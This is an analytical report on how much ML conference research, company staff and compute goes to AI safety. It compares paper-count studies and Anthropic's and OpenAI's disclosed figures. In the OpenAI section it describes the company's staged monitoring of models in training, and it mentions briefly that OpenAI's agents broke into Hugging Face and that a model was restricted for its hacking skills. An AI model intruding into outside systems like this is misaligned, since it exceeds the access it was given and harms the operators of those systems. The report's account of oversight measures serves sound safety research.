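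Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

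This rule could discourage the conversations that evaluators most need. An employee who thinks her manager is hiding a problem would have to tell OpenAI that she wanted to discuss it with Apollo. Only weeks earlier, the company had dismissed METR's main contact over how he communicated with outsiders. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would let her speak without first identifying herself to her employer.

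## How much machine learning research is about safety, and who does it?

Many more researchers publish at machine learning conferences than work on the safety teams or as evaluators at a few AI companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the safety papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

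The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
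| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers is more informative than the number of safety papers, because AI conferences have grown so fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Safety papers would have multiplied in those years even if researchers had become no more interested in safety. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of accepted papers at the three conferences grew about 4-fold, while the number of safety papers grew 111-fold.

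NeurIPS comes late in the year, and by early September 2026 the team had not added its 2026 papers. If NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers and 6 percent of them are about safety, safety's share for 2026 will fall to 7.6 percent. If 10 percent are, it will rise to 8.9 percent. The three conferences have had similar safety shares so far, so a large change is unlikely.

The team warns that the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is fuzzy. Anyone can read the model's reasoning for each paper, but the post doesn't estimate how often the model is wrong. The team also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and people sometimes disagree. Some of the 2,328 safety papers may therefore have little to do with the existential risks that worry many of the forum's readers.

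Interest in safety was growing before 2019. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that research increased significantly from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* found steady growth from 2016. These increases coincide with the open letter of 2015 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, but neither study shows that these publications caused the growth. Very little of the early work appeared at the three conferences, at least by the 2026 post's definition.

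### Why other counts are lower

Other studies put safety's share at 2 or 3 percent. Some cover earlier years or a much larger literature, and their definitions differ.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, is the study most like the forum post. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. A language model first picked out papers that might be about safety or ethics. A second model then removed those in which that concern was only a side note, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Without this second step, the safety share would be about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher each year, so the choice of threshold changes the share almost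 as much as a year of growth does.

Both studies give 1.5 percent for 2023, and their figures for 2025 are within half a point of each other. Both used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, so they may share mistakes, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Silva and Oduro checked some of their results with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85 percent of the time on whether that concern was one of the paper's main aims. But most papers passed this second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One author then judged the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29 of them.

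Georgetown's ETO counts articles from far beyond the leading conferences. Its *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research. That share is approximate, because ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the total at about 1.2 million articles, and the two rounded counts give 2.5 percent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, still about 2 percent of the total.

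*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, covers papers from twelve conferences. Roytburg and Miller searched for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that only happened to use those words. Of 102,329 papers, 2,874 (2.8 percent) matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

| Source | What counts as safety | Papers searched | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
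| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Work on frontier models and misalignment, including interpretability | 55,794 at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Almost the same, if safety is a main aim | 69,290 at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | Also robustness, verification and explainability | 102,329 at twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8% overall |
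| ETO | Very broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | About 1.2 million English-language articles | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO, updated | The same | English-language articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% |

ETO's figure in the table is an average over earlier years, so the table does not show that leading conferences give four times as much attention to safety as the rest of AI research. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences in the forum post accepted 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7 percent. ETO's share for roughly the same period was about three times higher.

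The difference probably comes from ETO's broad definition of safety, which it says was meant to capture "everything in the ballpark." Its total is also very broad, with about 32 percent of the articles concerning computer vision and 15 percent robotics. The broad definition raises safety's share and the broad total lowers it, so the 2 percent can't be converted into a figure for the leading conferences.

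Safety articles in ETO's data grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121 percent. Safety's share must therefore have nearly doubled in those years, which ETO's average of 2 percent does not show.

Silva and Oduro measured how much the definition of safety matters by comparing their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that both studies covered. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller's language model had labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first screen put 27 percent under safety, 31 percent under reliability and explainability, 10 percent under ethics, and 32 percent under general machine learning. Many in the last group used safety vocabulary in another sense. For example, "conservative" reinforcement learning keeps a system close to its training data, often just to improve performance. Both pairs of researchers found that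 safety made up about 3 percent of conference papers between 2020 and 2025, but they mostly counted different papers.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks academic publications on "responsible AI" rather than safety research alone. This category includes safety and robustness, but also privacy, data stewardship and environmental sustainability. A paper on the electricity use of data centers could count as responsible AI, though it wouldn't count as safety research in any of the other studies. The index's publication totals are therefore a poor estimate of the number of safety papers.

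Safety research in the narrower sense made up about 6 percent of papers at leading conferences in 2025 and about 8 percent in 2026, according to the best estimates. The other 92 percent in 2026 includes what Ngo calls applications research as well as capability research.

### What the safety papers study

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 2,328 safety papers, of which 1,114 (48 percent) are about interpretability or alignment training. Several topics prominent in public debate are almost absent. The results from the ten conferences are similar.

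| Topic | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a model | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Train models to act as people intend | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Help models resist inputs designed to cause errors | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
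| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems that may know more than their supervisors | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | Look for models that mislead people to reach their own goals | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
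| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave in order to study them | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | Study how AI might help someone cause an outbreak | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

The boundaries between topics are unreliable. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25 percent of the papers in each column, but red-teaming is much more common in one column and adversarial robustness in the other, evidently because the two models labeled research on attacks differently.

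The two largest topics are also among those that may speed up capabilities. Excluding both from safety research would lower safety's share of all the papers since 2019 from 4.2 percent to 2.2 percent. That would be too strict, because researchers in both areas often aim to prevent harm.

The topics of safety papers have changed as language models have spread. According to Silva and Oduro, work on understanding models fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacks, defenses, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations grew from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems that MIRI long pursued, fell from 18 percent to less than 1 percent. The 2020 share was only six of 34 papers, however, so the decline reflects growth in other safety research more than a loss of interest in the theory.

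In the forum post, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the early years, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro count robustness in narrow vision models as reliability research, which may explain the disagreement. There are only a few dozen safety papers a year, so moving ten of them to another class is enough to change which topic is largest.

Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk account for 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers. They conclude that little published research addresses the catastrophic risks used to justify the field. The same four topics account for 101 of the 2,328 papers in the forum post, which includes papers from 2026. The proportion may therefore be rising, but it is still only about 4 percent.

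Their conclusion goes too far, though. Each paper has only one main topic, so a study that examines a model's internals to detect deception may count as interpretability. Alignment researchers may also be trying to prevent a catastrophe without writing about one. Some of the missing work appears elsewhere, such as in the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Control is more likely to be neglected at conferences, since nine papers in eight years is very few even if the model misclassified several times that number.

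Safety papers also rely heavily on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. About 94 percent use them, while about 1 percent include studies of people and 0.8 percent examine deployed systems. Relying on automated metrics makes sense for a study of a model's internals, but less so for a study of a safeguard, which may work on a benchmark and fail when thousands of people try to get around it.

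Silva and Oduro's main concern is whose safety the field studies. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the definition of safety usually assigns social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked the language of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

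Some of those papers report defects in safety methods. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, can harm people who use African American English. They published this work as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers might never learn about these harms. The two groups therefore have a practical reason to read each other's work, whether or not one accepts Wynter's argument.

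### Who writes safety papers?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also looked for links between the papers and a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. Software searched the papers' opening pages and acknowledgments for the names of these groups, and a language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, a thank-you or a passing mention. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a verified link.

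In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to the dedicated safety community. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 percent. The number of papers with such a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting percentage. The team also estimates that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and it couldn't retrieve the text of 45 papers from 2026. Even if all 45 had a link and the team had found every missed affiliation, the share for 2026 would be only about 21 percent. The list itself is a bigger source of uncertainty, because papers from a safety group that isn't on it count as work by outsiders, and because it includes Google DeepMind, most of whose work is not about safety.

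MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's count is too high relative to the companies' counts because the team credited it with some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. Open Philanthropy was the most common philanthropic funder, acknowledged in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10.

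Mainstream researchers taking up safety problems may explain the growth outside this community. Language models became the main subject of much machine learning research after 2022, and anyone who studies them soon encounters jailbreaks, deception and unexplained behavior. A university group may work on these problems without having applied to a safety program. If this is what happened, the people who wanted safety to become a normal part of the field have had considerable success.

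Another explanation is that more researchers now label their work as safety research. They might once have presented a method that makes a chatbot's answers more popular as work on dialogue systems, but they can now call it alignment. A language model that classifies papers by title and abstract alone will tend to count such a paper as safety research, so the safety share could rise without much change in what researchers do.

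Silva and Oduro found some evidence against the second explanation. As the number of papers in their study grew, the papers became more focused on safety. If the label had merely spread, more papers should have mentioned safety only in passing. But this finding comes from the test with a kappa of 0.46, and a paper could pass that test if its abstract exaggerated its safety aims.

*Mind the Gap!*, however, found that of the 20,690 people who wrote a safety or ethics paper between 2020 and 2025, only 4,564 wrote more than one. Most contributors seem not to specialize in the subject, which is consistent with both loose labeling of papers and casual interest in a fashionable topic. But some were students or newcomers who had not yet had time to write another paper. A better test would be to follow the people who published their first safety paper in 2024 and count how many were still working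 on safety three years later.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The growth is too large for wording alone to explain, since researchers would hardly have written hundreds of papers on jailbreaks in 2019, when few people used chatbots. Researchers can apply the safety label most loosely to work on alignment training.

ETO's broader data give an idea of where safety researchers work. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organization (21 percent of the world's total) and 6,772 from China (12 percent). The American share is higher among the most cited articles, at about 30 percent. Output grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles of any university, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588.

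It would be misleading to compare these figures with ETO's previous update and conclude that America's share is falling, because ETO must have changed its data or its method between the two. The previous update attributed 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, to American organizations. The newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, when American output was much higher, so the count should have risen, but it fell by more than 1,500.

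### Do the groups write together?

*Mind the Gap!* maps co-authorship, but it compares safety researchers with ethics researchers, not with capability researchers. Among people with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also found that five or fewer co-authorship links connected 17 percent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they kept the same network and shuffled the researchers' labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the separation is real but moderate. About half of the repeat authors had keywords from both fields in their papers, which doesn't suggest that the two groups are closed to each other.

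The study also claims that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because 58 percent of the shortest paths between them pass through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. But the figure was 53 percent with shuffled labels. With either the real or the shuffled labels, removing the 100 best-connected authors left no paths through the top 1 percent. This dependence seems to come mostly from a few professors at these conferences co-writing papers with very many people, and only slightly from the division between safety and ethics.

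In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh map the words used in papers rather than the people who wrote them. They searched two databases for AI papers containing terms such as "safe," "robust" or "align," added papers found through the references of 11 influential works, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 by reading them. They then linked any two terms that appeared in the same abstract. The terms formed four clusters: the effects of AI on people and society, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks.

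Much of this vocabulary is common in machine learning and control engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which engineers would want to handle even if they didn't think of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. But a search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on robustness, and their search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences. Shared words also don't show that the people who use them have worked together.

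None of this measures how often safety researchers collaborate with capability researchers, but they do attend the same conferences. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97 percent of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body devoted to safety, also takes part in machine learning conferences, and its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers and a workshop. Companies and outsiders seem to cooperate too. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers in the forum post but led only 42, so most of their papers were joint work led by someone else.

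Citation counts are not much better evidence of integration. ETO found that safety articles received an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Those citations could come from capability researchers or mainly from other safety researchers, and a few heavily cited papers can raise an average a great deal. The forum post's team suggests studying whether papers from safety organizations cite work by outsiders. The same method could show whether papers on training larger models cite safety research, which would be better evidence of integration than attendance at the same conference.

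### What a count of papers misses

Conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the forum post's team considers a large part of safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind. In one of them, a progress update, the interpretability team reports poor results with sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, and says it has decided to give them lower priority. A count of conference papers would not include this update, though it could save other teams months of work.

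Publication counts can't settle whether safety's share of all research is higher or lower than its share of published papers, because companies keep some safety research and much of their capability research private. Suppose that conferences publish 12,000 papers in a year, 1,000 of them on safety, and that companies complete another 10,000 projects without publishing them. If 500 of those projects are about safety, its share of all the work falls from 8.3 to 6.8 percent. If 2,000 are, it rises to 13.6 percent. The lower figure seems more likely, because companies have stronger commercial reasons to hide a better training method than a safety result.

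A paper count also gives a minor variation on a known jailbreak the same weight as a method that every developer adopts. Navaie's pilot study suggests that quality may be a problem even in published work. None of the ten alignment papers it examined included independent verification, and none of those on RLHF or interpretability tested the worst case. The papers did best at stating their limitations. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28 percent. A new paper can also rarely include a check by people outside the team that wrote it. But someone has to do those checks later, and conferences tend to prefer new results to replications.

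## How much of their staff and compute do AI companies give to safety?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell a Bloomberg Opinion columnist how many of their employees work on safety. The columnist then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. In March 2026, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, which together had more than 11,000 employees, according to the column in Mint. That is a little over 3 percent of their staff.

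### Counting people

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who do safety-related work, including alignment, security and trying to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted some people listed only as a "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws.

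This method can make the count too low because it misses employees who say little about their work online, which is common at secretive companies. It can also make the count too high by including bug bounty participants, who are often not employees, and security workers, who may do no research.

The total of 11,000 employees is also a problem, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If 4,000 of them did research, and all 373 safety staff were among those 4,000, safety staff would make up 9 percent of researchers.

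OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company was far below "the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". xAI did not respond.

The objection is plausible, but it is hard to credit a company with safety staff it won't count. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, their real share would be about 7 percent, and if it found only a quarter, about 14 percent. The estimate is good enough to show that most employees at these companies don't work full time on safety, but not to rank the companies.

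Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team achieves. According to the column, about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of its work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. A small safety team could also do important work if it had enough compute.

Anthropic has since moved more people to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for laws on frontier AI and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and inference (running trained models). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reported that the company announced on November 30 that more than 100 others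 would move too, including some senior technical leaders.

Anthropic's safety staff may have grown by less than the rough doubling that comparing this with Glass.ai's 119 suggests. Glass.ai made its estimate eight months earlier, and Anthropic says it was too low even then. The people who moved also may not all have gone into safety research. Anthropic's recent security work includes fixing more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems, building restricted computing clusters and replacing software from outside suppliers. This work makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, but much of it is ordinary security engineering.

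The transfers may also be temporary. Anthropic has put off its next pre-training run until January, so some of the people who would have worked on it may go back when it starts. A better measure would be how many of the transferred staff still work on safety a year later.

Even so, the transfers are stronger evidence of a change in priorities than new hiring would be. A company that hires 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers can truthfully say its safety team is growing. Anthropic moved people to safety from training and running models, which reduced the staff on capability work.

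### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Five days later, Anthropic published a figure for one part of those efforts.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure how much of their research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is divided. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety in the week from July 13 to July 20, 2026. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent.

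When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted all of it as capability work. It therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This rule lowers the safety share, but the figures also depend on which projects Anthropic considers mainly about safety, and classifying those generously could raise the share again.

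Safety received 6 percent of Anthropic's total research and development compute and, it appears, 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents these figures as a range, saying that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". If the 12 percent does cover only AI-driven research, safety's share of the remaining compute must be below 6 percent. That share would be 4.5 percent if AI-driven research used a fifth of the compute, and 2 percent if it used two-fifths.

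Both numbers also leave out the compute that serves customers. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research and development that week, safety research got about 3 percent of the company's total compute.

One week is a short sample because the amount of capability work varies a lot. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, and capability research uses 94 during a large training run but 44 after it ends, safety's share doubles from 6 to 12 percent without any increase in safety research. A company that could choose its sample week could pick one with a high safety share. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but one week of data is not enough to tell whether that week was typical.

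Anthropic also points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher who spends a month working out how to argue that a model is safe may use almost no compute. Safety's share of staff could therefore be well above its share of compute. But a team may also use little compute because its company won't give it more, as Fortune reported of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so a low figure doesn't show how much compute a team needs.

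### OpenAI's 20 percent

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the system that monitors its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent because the two measure different things.

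OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

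OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model whose hacking skills worried OpenAI, the company monitors all inference with tools. OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute the monitoring covers, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

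The 20 percent applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, so nobody can convert it into a safety share without knowing how much that is. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute before it adds any monitoring. If it monitors 10 of them, that takes 2 more units, or about 2 percent of the new total of 102. If it monitors 50, that takes 10 more, or about 9 percent of 110. Even if it monitored everything, the share would be about 17 percent, or 20 units out of 120. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

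Most of the compute used for monitoring also goes to running detectors. Designing a better detector is safety research, but running one is closer to routine security work. Monitoring grows with capability work, so if OpenAI doubles the training it monitors, it will use about twice as much compute on monitoring without learning anything new about safety. If its researchers found an equally good method that needed half the compute, the 20 percent would fall to 10, so a higher figure is not always better.

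| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Work mainly on safety | Compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 |
| Anthropic, 12% | Work mainly on safety | Compute for AI-driven research and development in the same week |
| OpenAI, 20% | Running the monitoring system | The inference compute that OpenAI monitors |
| OpenAI, 20% (2023 pledge) | Research on controlling superhuman systems | The compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years |

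Three weeks later, The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* mentioned a "20% compute overhead on safety monitoring" without repeating that the figure applied only to the monitored work.

OpenAI also moved compute between models that summer. Altman said "We've shifted a lot of compute" in remarks quoted by thezvi, and OpenAI's measurements, published in September, give some idea of where it went. On August 7, the company restricted Astra to more secure systems because of preliminary evidence of the model's hacking skills. In the following week, the chip capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the capacity allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

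These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the capacity before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. The total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute remains valuable when new controls are introduced and shifts to other uses.

The measurements divide compute by model rather than purpose, so they don't show how much went to safety. Some may have gone there, because OpenAI was giving safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new secure systems. But a capability team could have used the freed chips to train another model. A company's announcement that it has restricted a dangerous model, or moved compute away from it, doesn't necessarily mean that safety research has gained anything.

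### What the companies publish

Outsiders can count a company's publications without its permission. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from five companies and six American universities. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and most came from a public research database. The team added work from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

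The team used a language model to help identify papers about "safety and reliability" from their titles and abstracts. This category covered technical and policy research on reducing harm or making models more reliable, before and after release. Many papers had authors from several institutions, so the team gave each institution credit in proportion to how many of the authors worked there. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

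Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Before this adjustment, the companies had 383 safety papers, and the study lists 2,157 company papers on "all generative AI". The unadjusted safety share is 15 percent if the 2,157 excludes the safety papers and 18 percent if it includes them. The study's numbers add up to its stated total of 9,439 papers only if the safety papers are excluded.

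These shares are much higher than safety's 6 percent share of papers at leading conferences in 2025. The study used a broader definition of safety and searched only papers on generative AI, so it left out much machine learning research that has little connection to safety.

Its average for companies also mostly reflects Google, whose researchers wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data included an early version of the InstructGPT work but apparently not the famous paper by Ouyang and colleagues.

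Strauss and colleagues' main criticism is that the companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of all company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright, compared with 6 percent of university papers. After the adjustment, six company papers were about how models influence people's behavior. The researchers think companies have little incentive to publish evidence that their products cause harm, since it could help people sue them. The companies may have studied these harms privately, but outsiders can't tell.

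In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) looked for trends at individual companies. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the title alone whether each was about safety. He then fitted a curve to each company's results over time. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023.

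He cautioned that the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index. He also thought that Anthropic's product teams might simply have started writing more. If a company publishes 10 safety posts every year while its posts about coding tools go from 5 to 20, safety's share falls from 67 to 33 percent with no drop in safety research.

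Readers of the version with comments found further problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version would have to include it. Almost everything on that blog is safety research, so leaving it out makes Anthropic's share too low and may explain some of the decline.

Another reader objected that the share that matters, safety's share of the work on frontier language models, can't be worked out from publications, because companies rarely publish research that makes those models more capable. They do publish scientific work, so Google DeepMind, which has a science program, appears to give safety a smaller share than companies without one. Finke wondered whether successful capability research might be published after about six months, but the reader replied that it is rarely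 published at all.

This objection is correct, and it also applies to Strauss and colleagues' study. They found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding research back for competitive reasons. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, 16 of them about safety, and then starts withholding 40 of its capability papers. Safety's share of its publications rises from 16 to 27 percent, though its researchers' work hasn't changed. Publications show which safety problems a company is willing to discuss, but they are the weakest of the three measures of its priorities.

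### Why integration makes the share harder to measure

Much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic now describe as safety happens inside ordinary model training. OpenAI is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behavior across more tasks. Anthropic is changing its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment, and before it adopts important new algorithms, it checks whether they would make a model harder to monitor. The people who do this work may also be responsible for making the same model better at mathematics.

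Safety's share of a company's research staff depends on how the staff are counted. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work only on safety and another 200 spend a quarter of their time on it. Counting only the full-time safety researchers gives a share of 5 percent. Counting working time gives 10 percent, because the 200 add the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers. Counting everyone who contributes to safety gives 25 percent. Critics are likely to quote the lowest figure and the company the highest, and both figures are accurate.

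Suppose the company closes its safety team and moves those 50 people to product teams, where they spend half their time on safety. The number of full-time safety researchers falls to zero, which exaggerates the loss, but safety's share of working time also falls, from 10 to 7.5 percent. The company could call this integration and truthfully say that as many people work on safety as before, and only a record of working time would show the cut.

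Compute is no easier to divide. A single training run may teach a model both to solve harder problems and to be honest about its mistakes, and engineers can't separate the compute used for each. If 6 percent of a company's research compute is mainly for safety and another 10 percent serves safety and capability equally, Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 percent. Counting half of the mixed compute as safety gives 11 percent, and counting all of it gives 16 percent.

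The companies have a point that outsiders undercount integrated safety work, but integration also makes the companies' own claims harder to check. Those that integrate safety most fully would therefore need to keep the most careful records.

### What a company would have to disclose

Readers can compare two developers only if both publish several figures, calculated by the same rules. A single percentage from each is not enough, even if it is calculated honestly.

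| Subject | What each company would publish |
|---|---|
| Staff | Working time spent on safety research, on running safeguards, on security and on mixed work, along with the total for all technical staff |
| Compute | The same categories for a whole quarter, as shares of research compute and of all compute |
| Growth | Safety compute and total compute, each compared with a fixed starting quarter |
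| AI agents | The compute that agents use for research, in the same categories |
| Promises | The compute promised to safety teams, the amount they requested and the amount they used |
| Research | The number of finished projects in each category, and how many the company published |
| Rules | Definitions with examples of mixed work, and recalculated past figures whenever a definition changes |

Figures on growth would keep readers from making the common mistake of treating a fall in safety's share as a cut in its compute. If a company's compute triples while safety's share falls from 6 to 4 percent, safety researchers have twice as much compute as before, but capability researchers have gained far more. Readers need the first fact to judge whether safety researchers have enough to work with and the second to judge whether capability is pulling ahead. A company could provide both by publishing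 growth since a starting quarter, without revealing how many chips it owns.

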